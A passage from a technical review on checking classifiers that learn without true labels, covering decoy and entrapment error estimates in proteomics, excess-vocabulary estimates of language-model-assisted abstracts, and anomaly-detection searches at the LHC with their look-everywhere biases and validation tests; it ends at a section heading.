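To identify the proteins in a sample, biologists cut them into short chains called peptides. A mass spectrometer breaks the peptides into fragments and measures the fragments' masses. Software then compares each measured spectrum with the spectra predicted for peptides in a database and reports the best match. Many of these matches are wrong, and biologists usually can't tell which ones.

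The reference sample here is artificial. The software also searches for decoys, which are real peptide sequences that have been reversed or shuffled. Decoys should not exist in the biological sample, so any match to one is false. Matches to the real sequences, called targets, are a mixture of correct and incorrect matches. This is positive-unlabelled learning with the roles reversed, since only the background has labels.

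Decoys let researchers estimate the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported matches that are false. Suppose there are as many decoys as targets, and a wrong match is equally likely to involve either. If 10,000 target matches and 100 decoy matches score above some threshold, about 100 of the target matches should be wrong, a rate of 1%.

Decoys can also serve as training data. Earlier classifiers needed matches known to be correct or incorrect and did not adapt to new data, as *A machine learning strategy that leverages large datasets to boost statistical power* recounts. Percolator, a widely used program, trains on each dataset separately. *Rescoring Peptide Spectrum Matches* explains that Percolator uses the decoy matches as negative examples and the highest-scoring target matches as positive ones. It learns a weighted combination of features that separates the two, rescores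 every match, and repeats the process a few times. Cross-validation guards against memorising individual matches. In tests of a search program called *Mistle*, Percolator increased accepted target matches by 4.4–17.4%.

The classifier is meant to separate correct matches from incorrect ones, but it could learn to separate decoys from real sequences instead. If it pushes half of the 100 decoy matches below the threshold but leaves the 100 wrong target matches above it, the estimated error rate falls to 0.5% while the true rate stays at 1%. Biologists would see more accepted matches at the same claimed error rate and might mistake this for an improvement.

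### Testing the error rates with entrapment

To check a program's claimed error rates, researchers add peptides to the search database that they know are absent from the sample, often from another species. Unlike decoys, these entrapment peptides are labeled as ordinary targets, so the program cannot learn to reject them by their label. Any that it reports are false discoveries.

Let $N_E$ be the number of entrapment peptides that the program reports, $N_T$ the number of original ones, and $r$ the size of the entrapment database relative to the original. If false discoveries are spread evenly over both databases, there should be $N_E/r$ among the original peptides for every $N_E$ among the entrapment ones. The estimated share of false discoveries in the whole list is therefore

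$$\frac{N_E\,(1 + 1/r)}{N_T + N_E}.$$

On average this is too high, because some of the original peptides are in the sample and so cannot be false discoveries. Leaving out the $1/r$ gives a lower bound, which counts only the entrapment peptides. Suppose a program claims an error rate of 1% and reports 9,900 original and 100 entrapment peptides from databases of equal size. The lower bound is 1% and the upper bound is 2%, so the test does not show whether the claim is true.

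Many researchers used the lower bound as if it proved a program was reliable. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 published entrapment studies and found that only three used a valid method to support such a claim. They also developed a more precise upper bound, which pairs each original peptide with a shuffled version of itself and accounts for which of the two scores higher.

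They tested the methods on a mixture of 18 known proteins. The new estimate closely followed the claimed error rates, whereas the older upper bound was too high. They then added castor bean peptides to the original database, 636 for every peptide that could really be present. Almost every false discovery would then be a castor peptide, so they could count the errors directly. Both upper bounds agreed well with the count.

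Wen and colleagues then examined widely used programs. In the older kind of experiment, the instrument selects and breaks apart one peptide at a time, and programs for these data generally stayed within their claimed error rates. In a newer kind of experiment, the instrument breaks up many peptides together, so their fragments overlap in the spectrum. None of the three popular programs examined for these data consistently stayed within its claimed rate. The errors were worse for whole proteins than for peptides, and especially bad for single-cell data.

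Biologists have begun to change their methods. *FastSpel* used Percolator-RESET, a modified version of Percolator, because of reports that the original may understate its errors. The evaluation of *ProjDIA* reports the share of entrapment peptides separately from the full estimate, which includes the $1/r$ term.

### Scientific text written with language models

Researchers can estimate how many scientific papers involve language models by using older papers as a reference sample. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so almost all earlier papers are free of its influence. Certain words became much more common afterwards. *Delving Into PubMed Records* lists "commendable", "meticulous", "intricate" and "realm" among those that early studies identified.

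Language also changes for other reasons, so a direct comparison of 2024 with 2022 could be misleading. One way to allow for this is to extend the earlier trend. Suppose 4.4% of abstracts contained a given word in 2021 and 4.6% in 2022. If this trend had continued, the share would have been 5% in 2024. If the actual share was 10%, the excess is 5 percentage points.

Let $q$ be the expected share without language models, $p$ the observed share, $\alpha$ the fraction of abstracts that a language model wrote or edited, and $a$ the share of those that contain the word. Then

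$$p = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,a, \qquad p - q = \alpha\,(a - q) \le \alpha.$$

The excess is therefore a lower bound on $\alpha$, whatever the value of $a$. In the example, language models must have been involved in at least 5% of the abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any of several such words can raise the bound, because it misses fewer of the affected abstracts.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They concluded that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were written with the help of language models. This lower bound varied by discipline, country and journal, and reached 40% in some groups. Part of the variation could reflect how carefully authors remove words typical of language models rather than how many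 authors use the models.

A good estimate for the whole population does not make it possible to judge single papers. Suppose we also know that 30% of the affected abstracts contain the word, perhaps from having a language model rewrite older ones. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{p - q}{a - q} = \frac{0.10 - 0.05}{0.30 - 0.05} = 20\%.$$

With 100,000 abstracts, the random error of this estimate is only about 0.4 percentage points. But of every 100 abstracts, 6 contain the word and involved a language model, while 4 contain it and did not. Someone who accused every author who used the word would be wrong 40% of the time and would miss 70% of the abstracts that involved a model. The population estimate works because it subtracts the expected number of uses that did not involve a model, which doesn't require identifying them.

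Its weak point is $q$. People may start to use the word more for some other reason, for instance because they pick it up from machine-written texts they read. If that raised the word's share to 7%, the lower bound would be 2% and the full formula would give 8%, even if no abstract was written with a language model. More abstracts would not reduce this error. If authors instead learn to delete the suspicious words, the excess shrinks but is still a valid lower bound.

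The COVID-19 pandemic also changed the vocabulary of biomedical papers, before ChatGPT was released, so an excess of new words is not enough to show that language models were involved. Kobak and colleagues base their conclusion on an abrupt rise in words that reflect style, and they find a larger effect than the pandemic's.

### Which results had an independent check

For the X-rays, researchers had diagnoses from laboratory tests and new images from other hospitals. Together these exposed the problem, but a drop in performance on outside data reveals only the shortcuts that fail there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed in similar ways in both of their datasets, so some of the performance that remained on outside data may also have been unrelated to disease.

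Membership inference can be checked just as directly on models with open training data. This check is usually impossible for the commercial models that people most want to investigate, so researchers have to assume that an attack works as well on them as on the open ones. Shi and colleagues found similar results for several other open models, which somewhat supports this assumption.

In proteomics, nobody knows the true content of an ordinary sample, but researchers can include peptides in the search that they know are absent from the sample. Any match to these peptides is false, so such matches can be used to check the overall error rate, though they don't show whether any particular match to the original peptides is correct. The check also assumes that the added peptides are as likely to be matched by mistake as the original ones.

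The estimates of machine-written text have the weakest check. Researchers can test how well trends in word use over, say, 2015–2017 predict word use in 2019. But nobody can observe how people would have written in 2024 without language models, just as nobody can observe the background in a mass window separately from a possible signal.

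## When the signal is faint or absent

Even with a perfect reference sample, which physicists can create in simulation, a classifier can miss a signal or appear to find one that does not exist. The number of events with any given features fluctuates by chance, and a small fluctuation looks like a small signal. If there is no signal, the classifier compares two samples from the same distribution and can learn only fluctuations.

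### Significance improvement

Suppose 300 of the 100,000 events in a signal region are signal. The expected significance is $300/\sqrt{99{,}700} = 0.95\sigma$, far too small to notice. If a cut keeps 30% of the signal and 1% of the background, 90 signal events remain among about 1,000 background events, and the significance rises to 2.85σ. This factor of 3 is the ratio of efficiencies from the sideband search, which physicists call the significance improvement:

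$$\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.01}} = 3.$$

Keeping every event gives an improvement of 1, while keeping a random half gives $0.5/\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$, which is worse than making no selection. If no threshold gives more than 1, the classifier does not help the search.

Moderate separation between the classes does not help much. The earlier example of two normal distributions has an AUC of 0.76, but the best threshold gives an improvement of only 1.26. Amram and colleagues note that classifiers with an AUC of about 0.7 sometimes give no improvement at all.

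The formula exaggerates the gain when few background events remain. With $s = 20$ signal events and $b = 4$ expected background events, $s/\sqrt{b}$ gives 10σ. In their 2026 study of large feature sets, Das and colleagues used a more accurate formula,

$$\sqrt{2\left[(s+b)\ln\left(1+\frac{s}{b}\right) - s\right]},$$

which gives 6.8σ.

### Why small signals disappear

The efficiencies of a classifier trained without true labels depend on how much signal the training data contain, whereas those of a classifier trained on simulated signal with true labels are the same however much signal is in the real data.

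To see why, suppose we divide the feature space of the 100,000 events into 100 cells with about 1,000 background events each, and that 30% of the signal, or 90 events, falls into one cell while the rest is spread thinly over the others. A simple classifier could select the cell with the largest excess over the expected background. The background in each cell fluctuates randomly by about 32 events, so the 90 signal events are an excess of 2.85σ. But the largest chance excess among the other 99 cells is typically about 2.5σ, and the classifier often selects one of them instead.

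| Signal events | Expected excess in the signal cell | Chance of selecting that cell |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.4σ | 16% |
| 300 | 2.85σ | 63% |
| 600 | 5.7σ | over 99% |

Halving the signal from 300 events to 150 makes choosing the correct cell about a quarter as likely. A wrong cell contains 1% of the background but only about 0.7% of the signal, so choosing it reduces the significance to almost nothing.

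Finke, Hein and colleagues (2023), in *Back to the Roots*, measured this effect on the LHC Olympics data, using a perfect reference sample and about 120,000 background events in the signal region. They trained ensembles of decision trees on the four standard features. The best improvement was 15, about 2 less than with true labels, and reaching it took roughly 500 signal events. With fewer signal events, the improvement fell. With 56 features, the improvement levelled off at about 40, and reaching 15 took fewer than half as many signal events as with four features.

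For a search, the number of signal events below which the improvement collapses matters more than the maximum improvement. The 500 signal events have a significance of 1.4σ before any cut, so improving this by a factor of about 4 would be enough for a discovery. Whether the factor is 15 or 40 then makes little difference, but a classifier that still works with 200 signal events could reveal a much rarer particle.

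Finke and colleagues also varied the amount of background. The improvement depended mainly on the initial $S/\sqrt{B}$ and hardly at all on sample size. In a sample four times as large, 1,000 signal events would therefore be about as easy to learn from as the original 500, even though the signal fraction is half as large. This agrees with the rule that the data needed grow as $1/(f_1-f_2)^2$.

Outlier detection does not have this limit. In one comparison in *The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021), a classifier trained on mixed samples raised a negligible excess above 5σ when there was plenty of signal. With less signal, the classifier found nothing, while an autoencoder still raised the significance by up to 3σ.

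### Features that carry no information

Nobody knows in advance which features will distinguish an unknown signal, so a broad search has to include many that turn out to be useless. Suppose we add a useless feature to the example and use it to divide each cell into ten. The 90 signal events are now spread over ten cells with about 100 background events each, an excess of only 0.9σ per cell. The largest chance excess among all 1,000 cells is typically more than 3σ, so this simple classifier will almost never find the signal, even though it is as large as before.

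Finke and colleagues tested this by adding features that were random noise. With five of them, a neural network's best improvement fell below 4. Even with 50 noise features, decision trees still did better than random selection.

The difference comes from how the two methods use features. A tree splits the data on one feature at a time and can ignore a feature that does not help. A neural network starts from weighted sums of all the features, so it has to learn which ones to disregard, and a faint signal gives it little evidence to learn from. To test this explanation, the researchers rotated the feature space, replacing the features with random combinations of them. The trees' best improvement fell by half, and they did no better than chance when three noise features were added before the rotation. The networks' performance dropped only slightly.

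Real features can also act as noise. Two of the four standard features measure two-prong structure, which hardly helps to identify three-prong jets. With these features, the networks were no better than random at finding a three-prong signal, while the trees achieved a modest improvement.

Large feature sets can still work well if the features describe real properties of the jets, as they did in Das and colleagues' study. Many of those features were closely related, but redundant features do less harm than noise because several of them can reveal the same signal. The researchers gave each model in the ensemble only 22 features, 20 of them chosen at random. This made the whole procedure about 20 times faster and raised the average initial significance needed for a discovery by only 0.01σ with a perfect reference sample and 0.05σ with plain sidebands.

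A narrower search can be more sensitive, but only to the signals it anticipates. For a two-prong signal, Das and colleagues got the best results at low signal levels by adding a single well-chosen feature per jet to the jet masses. The same feature was useless for a six-prong signal. Amram and colleagues explain that statisticians have proved no test can be powerful against every possible deviation, so a search has to favour some.

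Physicists can use prior knowledge to search for a faint signal without committing to one signal model. Cheng, Singh and Nachman (2024), in *Incorporating Physical Priors into Weakly-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, use a range of possible models as a loose guide, because earlier methods become significantly less sensitive when the signal is faint. Pretraining a network on other data can also help, since it restricts the patterns the network is likely to learn from the few signal events available.

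### Choosing a model without labels

Researchers usually choose a classifier's type, its settings and when to stop training by using the cross-entropy on validation data, which are events held back from training. But cross-entropy is an average over all events, nearly all of which are background, so it depends little on how well the classifier identifies a rare signal.

Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025), in *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, proposed a measure called ARGOS. Let $r_1$ be the share of signal-region events that pass a cut and $r_2$ the share of reference events that pass. Then

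$$\text{ARGOS} = \frac{r_1}{\sqrt{r_2}} - \sqrt{r_2}.$$

With a perfect reference sample, $r_2 = \varepsilon_B$ and $r_1 = f\varepsilon_S + (1-f)\varepsilon_B$. Substituting these gives

$$\text{ARGOS} = f\left(\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}} - \sqrt{\varepsilon_B}\right).$$

The signal fraction $f$ is unknown but the same for every classifier applied to the data, so the classifier with the highest ARGOS at a fixed background efficiency also has the highest significance improvement. At strict cuts $\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}$ is small, so ARGOS can also help choose the threshold.

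In the example with 300 signal events, 1.087% of the signal-region events and 1% of the reference events pass the cut, so ARGOS is 0.0087. This is a rescaled version of the excess, because multiplying ARGOS by the square root of the event count (100,000) gives 2.75, which is the observed excess of 87 events divided by its expected fluctuation.

The two measures differ most clearly during the training of a neural network, which passes through the data many times. In one run with 400 added signal events, the network did not find the signal until about the 30th pass, or epoch. By then the validation cross-entropy had been getting worse for some time, because the network was memorising background fluctuations. Early stopping, which ends training when the validation loss stops improving and returns to the best epoch, would have discarded the epochs in which the network found the signal.

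Hein and colleagues used cross-entropy and ARGOS to select the ten best epochs of each run. With plain sidebands as the reference sample, the improvement was below 10 at 900 or fewer added signal events when they selected by cross-entropy, but only at about 600 or fewer when they used ARGOS. ARGOS also led to better choices of settings. When they used cross-entropy to choose between types of classifier for CATHODE, they ended up with a clearly inferior kind of decision tree in three of ten runs.

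ARGOS increases with any excess over the reference sample, whatever its cause. With plain sidebands, choosing epochs by ARGOS increased background sculpting, because the selected networks were better at detecting the mismatch between the sidebands and the actual background. Choosing features by ARGOS is riskier still, because it would tend to select features that the background template models poorly. A significance computed from the same events used to choose the model is also biased.

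### The look-everywhere effect

A p-value is the probability that background alone would produce an excess at least as large as the observed one. An excess of 3σ corresponds to a p-value of 0.13%, and 5σ to about one in 3.5 million. These figures assume that the selection was fixed before anyone looked at the data. In 25 independent tests on pure background, the chance that at least one p-value is below 1% is $1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 22\%$.

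Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) point out in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that it also occurs in medicine. If researchers search a trial's data for a group of patients who seem to benefit from a treatment, then use the same patients' data to test the treatment, it can appear effective even if it does nothing.

A search that scans a list of masses can correct for the number of places it examined. A classifier has no such list, since it can respond to a fluctuation of almost any shape anywhere in the feature space. Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, therefore call its version the look-everywhere effect. They demonstrated it with 25,000 background events that had two normally distributed features. They divided the central part of the feature space into a grid of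 25 bins, selected the bin with the highest count relative to the expected background, and calculated a p-value for it in three ways:

- **The same data.** They used the same events to select the bin and to calculate the p-value. Small p-values were much too common.
- **Separate data.** They counted the events in the selected bin in another 25,000 events. The p-values were correct.
- **Five-fold cross-validation.** They divided the original events into five parts, or folds. For each fold, they selected a bin using the other four, then counted the fold's events in that bin. They added up the five counts and calculated one p-value. The results were better than with the same data, but very small p-values were still too common.

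Neural networks showed the same pattern when trained on these events without early stopping. So did decision trees.

### Why the folds are not independent

In cross-validation, no event helps to train the classifier that selects it, so the p-value for each fold on its own is correct. The p-value for the combined count may not be, because each fold also helps to determine the selections applied to the others.

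Two folds are enough to show the problem. Suppose there are 25 equally likely bins and no signal. The bin with the largest excess in fold A is tested in fold B, and vice versa. The two bins usually differ, but one time in 25 they coincide by chance. The excess in that bin is then typically about 2σ in each fold, and the combined significance is about $(2+2)/\sqrt2 = 2.8\sigma$. An excess this large should appear in about 0.26% of background-only experiments, but here it appears in about 2%.

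This also explains why the bias mainly affects very small p-values. A modest excess in the full data tends to be uneven across the folds, so the folds select different bins. A large one is likely to show up in several folds, which then select the same bin and all count its excess.

With more than two folds, the training sets also overlap. Any two of them share three quarters of their events with five folds and eight ninths with ten, so the classifiers become more alike. Hein and colleagues compared two, five and ten folds and found that the bias increased each time the number of folds went up, for the bins as well as for networks and trees.

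Shyamsundar, Smith and Szewc had reached the same conclusion in a June 2025 talk, *Unaccounted-for look-elsewhere effect in k-fold cross adaptive anomaly searches*. They simulated a five-fold search for a peak in one variable, with events selected using two others. They ran 100,000 experiments, each with about 100,000 background events. For comparison, they used a version with twice as much data and chose the selections using a separate set of events. The selections then don't depend on the events being counted, so the p-values are valid.

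Shyamsundar and colleagues noted that an earlier check of the method by Collins and colleagues used only 1,000 simulated experiments. On average, just one or two of these would exceed 3σ by chance, too few to reveal a bias at high significance. Shyamsundar and colleagues also tried adding random noise during training to make the classifiers less dependent on the data, but this only moved the bias to smaller p-values and made the selections more random.

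The ATLAS and CMS searches for jet pairs also combined the events from their folds. The collaborations checked the p-values of their procedures, so the general result does not show that their published significances are wrong. But it means such checks have to cover the whole procedure and extend to the significance a search might claim.

### Early stopping and lost sensitivity

The look-everywhere effect is a form of overfitting, so methods that limit overfitting should reduce it. In the two-feature test, early stopping removed the neural networks' bias with five-fold cross-validation and reduced it when the networks were trained and tested on the same data.

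Early stopping made almost no difference for trees. A tree divides events into groups and scores each group by the share of its training events that came from the signal region. Even if the groups were random, those shares would reflect chance fluctuations. Early stopping prevents the tree from making ever finer groups but does not remove the fluctuations from the scores. Trees also search for the best cut at every step, which may lead classifiers trained on overlapping data to make similar selections.

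Hein and colleagues then repeated the tests on LHC Olympics data with 120,000 events in each sample. The biases seen in the earlier tests were larger here, probably because there are more opportunities for fluctuations with four features than with two. The researchers corrected the p-values by estimating how often each one actually occurred in background-only samples. They could not do this for trees, or for networks without early stopping, when testing on the training data, because some of the calculated p-values were zero.

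They also added signal to measure how much each choice reduced sensitivity. Classifiers trained on all the data were the best at finding it, and those trained on half were the worst. Early stopping made networks less sensitive in every case, since it often ended training before the networks had learned to detect the signal. Five-fold cross-validation was the best practical compromise because each classifier trained on 80% of the data, all events counted towards the result, and the remaining bias was small enough to correct. A separate test set is still the safest option when a correction is impractical.

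### Calibrating with background-only experiments

The most direct correction is to repeat the entire search on many pseudo-experiments, which are artificial datasets that contain only background, training a new classifier each time. The correct p-value is the fraction of pseudo-experiments that produce a result at least as extreme as the real one. This accounts for the look-everywhere effect, even if the classifier trains and tests on the same data, because every pseudo-experiment involves the same search for fluctuations.

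Grosso and colleagues consider this the gold standard because it gives correct p-values and uses all the data for both training and testing. However, establishing a significance of 5σ takes about ten million pseudo-experiments, which would take 19 years on one computer if each needed one minute of training. For ordinary scans over mass, physicists can extrapolate from far fewer simulations, but the mathematics behind this generally does not apply to trained classifiers.

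The calibration is also only as accurate as the background model that generates the datasets. If the real reference sample and target data would be interchangeable without signal, one can instead pool their events and repeatedly reassign them to the two samples at random. This needs no simulation, but each reassignment requires retraining the classifier. The method also fails if the two backgrounds differ, as they usually do to some extent in sideband searches. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proposes another form of calibration for the same problem.

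Limiting the detail that a model can learn makes calibration easier because the model can fit fewer fluctuations, but it can also make the model miss a signal confined to a very small part of the feature space. Grosso and colleagues recommend full calibration for models that train quickly, such as decision trees, and, for slower ones, cross-validation with a correction. They caution that nobody has established how reliable such corrections are at high significance. If physicists try several models and report the most significant result, the calibration has to include that choice.

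### Why upper limits require retraining

A search that finds nothing usually reports an upper limit on the signal. At the conventional 95% confidence level, a signal at the limit would have had a 95% chance of producing a larger excess than the one observed. Suppose we expect 1,000 background events to pass a cut, and 1,000 events do. A signal that added about 52 events after the cut would have had about a 95% chance of giving a higher count. If a fixed classifier keeps 30% of the signal, the limit is $52/0.3 \approx 170$ signal events before the cut.

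A classifier trained on the target data has no single efficiency to use in this calculation, because its efficiency depends on how much signal the data contained. If there was none, the classifier learned only fluctuations and might keep 1% of a simulated signal. Dividing 52 by 1% gives a limit of 5,200 events. But if the data had contained 5,200 signal events, the classifier would have learned to recognise them and kept far more than 1%, so this limit is much too weak. Using the 30% efficiency of a classifier trained on a strong signal would make the limit too strict.

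The solution is to add simulated signal to the data at several strengths and retrain the classifier each time. The results might look like this:

| Signal events added | Share kept after retraining | Signal events kept |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 4 |
| 400 | 10% | 40 |
| 600 | 20% | 120 |

The limit is about 430 added events, where the number of signal events kept reaches 52. ATLAS first used this procedure for its 2020 search, and CMS later described a more detailed version.

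The whole analysis has to run again for every type of signal, every strength and every source of systematic uncertainty. According to Amram and colleagues, this currently takes too much computing to be practical for a wide range of possible particles. The real data may also already contain a signal too weak to detect, which would help the classifier learn the added signal and make the limit look stricter than it should be. CMS studied this possibility and found no significant effect on its limits, but the result may not hold for other searches.

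Physicists outside the collaborations usually cannot calculate limits for their own theories, because retraining the classifier requires the signal-region data, which the experiments often do not release. Outlier detection is easier to reuse because its classifier does not change when signal is added. An experiment can therefore publish the trained model, as CMS did for a search involving a Higgs boson and an unusual jet.

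## Checking a result when the truth is unknown

Physicists usually settle every step of an analysis before they look at the signal region, so that the data cannot influence their choices. They can do this with a classifier trained on simulation or an autoencoder trained on background, because they can test and freeze the model beforehand. But a classifier that trains on the signal region does not exist until they use those data, and different data would have produced a different classifier. Amram and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole procedure, from training to the final fit, on substitute data. The tests have to check whether the procedure reports a signal when there is none and whether it finds a signal that is present.

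### Three samples without signal

To address the first question, the ATLAS physicists ran their second jet-pair search on three kinds of test data, described in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*.

One test sample is a control region made of real jet pairs that the search discards. The search used only pairs whose jets differ by less than 1.2 in rapidity, a measure of direction relative to the beam, and the control region contains the pairs above 1.2. These events went through the real detector and include any faults that a simulation would miss. But several jet features vary with the rapidity difference, so the sample does not exactly reproduce the correlations in the search data, and a bias could stay hidden. The sample may also contain another kind of signal. Amram and colleagues give the example of a new particle that decays into three or more jets, two of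 which could have very different rapidities.

Simulated background certainly contains no signal, and physicists can apply the same selection to it as to the data. But it may not accurately reproduce the detector effects and correlations in real data. It is also too easy a test for SALAD, which corrects simulated events to match real ones, if the test data come from the same simulation and so need no correction.

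Simulated samples are often too small as well. The sample in the CMS Collaboration's search was equivalent to 26.8 inverse femtobarns, compared with 138 for the real data. The false significance from a reference mismatch grows as the square root of the number of events, so a mismatch that produces 2σ in the full data would produce only $2\sqrt{26.8/138} = 0.9\sigma$ in this sample. Weighting simulated events to represent different processes can also make their statistical fluctuations too small. If 10,000 events each have a weight of 0.01, they add up to 100, but that total fluctuates by only about 1%, while a count of 100 real events fluctuates by 10%. A classifier would therefore learn more easily from the weighted events than from real data. CMS avoided this by drawing simulated events in proportion to how often each process occurs and counting each one once.

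ATLAS made the third kind of test data by a new method called down-up-sampling:

1. Select a small random part of the search data.
2. Train a generator on it to learn how the jet features are distributed at each pair mass.
3. Take the pair masses from the full data and generate features for each, which gives an artificial dataset of the original size.

The random selection leaves the signal fraction unchanged but makes the signal much harder to learn. For example, 1,000 signal events among 115,000 background events have a significance of about 3σ. A 1% sample would have about 10 signal events among 1,150 background events, or 0.3σ, which is too weak for the generator to learn. This works only if the signal is rare, but earlier searches would probably have found a common one. The method also copies the pair masses from the full data, but an earlier search had found no peak in them.

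The physicists checked this reasoning on the pairs with large rapidity differences. They added enough simulated signal to produce a 3σ excess in their search. After they down-up-sampled the same data, they found no excess in any window.

The artificial events should have realistic correlations, and physicists can generate as many datasets as they need. But generators tend to produce smooth distributions and too few extreme events. Artificial data may therefore be easier to model than real data for methods that also use a generator, such as CATHODE or CURTAINS. Amram and colleagues suggest making the test data with a very different type of generator from the method's own. ATLAS used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic examples, whereas CURTAINS uses normalizing flows. This should reduce the problem, although both kinds of model still tend to produce smooth distributions.

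### The pass rule and the failed window

ATLAS tested each mass window separately on three kinds of test data. A window stayed in the search only if the median and spread of its significances were both below 1σ on each kind.

Seven of the eight windows passed. In the lowest, which failed, individual jet masses depend on the pair mass differently than at higher masses, which makes the background harder to model. Down-up-sampling was the most demanding of the three tests, and Amram and colleagues report that the other two did not fully reveal the bias at low masses. With only a control region and a simulation, the physicists might have kept a window prone to false excesses.

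A window can pass with a noticeable bias. If the median were 0.9σ instead of zero, background alone would produce an apparent 3σ excess about 13 times as often as it should. ATLAS therefore also corrected the final results. It ran the search on ten down-up-sampled datasets, fitted a straight line to the average significance as a function of mass, and subtracted the fitted value from the significance in the real data. The largest correction was 0.5σ, and a bias of that size would make apparent 3σ excesses almost five times as common as they should be. ATLAS applied the correction only where it lowered the significance, and never let the corrected value fall below zero.

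Ten datasets are enough to estimate an average but not to measure how often rare results occur. A 3σ excess should appear by chance about once in 740 tests, so these datasets provide almost no direct evidence about how often the procedure produces one. The rule also does little to catch a procedure that finds too few events, because a negative median is also below 1σ. The 2.98σ deficit that ATLAS found in its lowest remaining window did not appear in the test data. It may be a chance fluctuation or come from some property of real events that none of the three samples reproduces.

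CMS found no false excesses in its simulated background. It also tried other curves for the background fit and accepted a bias of up to 1σ in the estimated signal strength.

### Comparing two samples with a classifier

Another check looks directly for a reference mismatch. If two samples follow the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart better than by guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

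1. Set aside a random part of the examples for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the rest to tell the two samples apart.
3. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.
4. Calculate how likely an accuracy at least this high would be if the samples followed the same distribution.

If the two samples are the same size, guessing on $n$ test examples gives an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. For 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, so guessing would exceed 50.8% accuracy about 5% of the time.

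The chance of detecting a real difference depends on how far the classifier's expected accuracy exceeds one half. If the excess is $\epsilon$ and the test allows 5% false alarms, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for this chance is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - 1.645/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Large differences need few examples. In one of their experiments, 201 test examples were enough to distinguish positive from negative facial expressions in 99.7% of trials. But if the expected accuracy is 50.5%, the chance of detecting the difference is only 26% with 10,000 test examples and rises to 94% with 100,000.

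Physicists often use the AUC instead of the accuracy. If the samples are identical, the AUC should be 0.5, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$ for $n$ test examples from each. With 5,000 from each, an AUC of 0.55 would be clear evidence of a mismatch, but 0.505 would not.

A pass means only that this classifier, with these features and this much data, did not find a difference between the samples. The test can miss a difference that matters to a search, because the AUC averages over all events while a search depends on the few with the highest scores. Suppose a background template and the real background each have 100,000 events and agree except in a small region, which holds 1,000 events in the template and 1,100 in the real background. A classifier that gives this region the highest scores, and scores everything else at random, has an AUC of 0.5005. The standard deviation is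 0.0013, so the template would almost certainly pass. A search that used the same scores to select only this region would find 1,100 events where it expected 1,000, a false excess of 3.2σ.

In *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016) found in simulations that accuracy detected differences less often than standard multivariate statistics did. This may be partly because accuracy uses the data inefficiently and counts only right and wrong answers. According to Amram and colleagues, tests based on the estimated likelihood ratio can also be more sensitive than accuracy or the AUC.

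A failed test is easier to use, because the examples that the classifier identifies most confidently show where the samples differ. But the failure doesn't show whether the difference matters for the search. The CATHODE template with an AUC of 0.55, for instance, was good enough to find the simulated signals. If physicists compare a template with the signal region, a failure could also be due to the signal they are looking for.

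### Adding a known signal

To answer the second question, physicists can add simulated signal to background and repeat the whole search, including the training. They have to try several amounts, because the classifier gets better as the signal gets stronger. Very large amounts matter little, since earlier searches would have noticed such a signal. Amram and colleagues suggest that a method should ideally raise an excess from below 3σ to 5σ, and must at least do better than the same search without the classifier's selection.

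ATLAS added 3σ signals to its data, and the search enhanced many of them. In the lowest window, each signal amounted to about 1,020 events, or 0.9% of the total.

CMS tested its anomaly detection methods by adding varying amounts of two signals to its simulated background, one with two-prong jets and one with three-prong jets. It compared the methods with simple cuts designed for each type of jet. Each cut improved the search for its own signal but was worse than no cut for the other, while all the anomaly detection methods improved the search for both. The result also depends on which signal events happen to be in the data, so when CMS measured how much signal the CATHODE classifier kept, it repeated the training with five random sets of signal events and averaged the results.

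A method can be tested by adding simulated signal events to either simulated background or real data. Only the second option tests how the method performs on real data, but those data may already contain a faint signal. Both tests assume that the simulated signal is realistic.

The choice of signals is a further limitation, because physicists who develop a method while watching how well it finds certain signals may unintentionally tune it to those signals, and it may do worse on others. Amram and colleagues propose keeping some signals for a single test once the method is final. Ideally, someone outside the team would choose these signals and not reveal what they are, as the organisers of the LHC Olympics did. Amram and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to arrange in a large collaboration.

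### Finding top quarks again

Researchers can test a classifier without simulated signal by checking whether it rediscovers a known particle. In the CMS test, top quarks made up about 1% of the events near the top quark's mass but most of the events the classifier selected.

CMS also ran the test with a higher signal fraction. Requiring signs of a bottom quark in the jet used for the mass window raised the share of top quarks from 1% to about 2.5%, and the classifier for the 105–220 GeV window improved. The best classifier came from a window of 145–250 GeV. In simulation, its significance improvement was only about 15% below that of a network trained with true labels on the same features.

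The physicists then asked whether they could have identified the particle from the selected jets alone. These jets had a typical mass of about 190 GeV, three prongs and signs of bottom quarks. The top quark's mass is about 175 GeV, but nobody had calibrated the jet masses for this test. Such properties are only a rough guide to the particle's identity, because a classifier that has learned to recognize the signal also selects the background events that most resemble it.

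The test left out several parts of the actual search. CMS had changed how it built the training samples and estimated the background, so the test did not check the fit to the pair mass, which would determine the significance of a real discovery. The physicists also knew the top quark's mass and tried only three windows, one of which failed, instead of scanning a wide range.

### Finding the Upsilon

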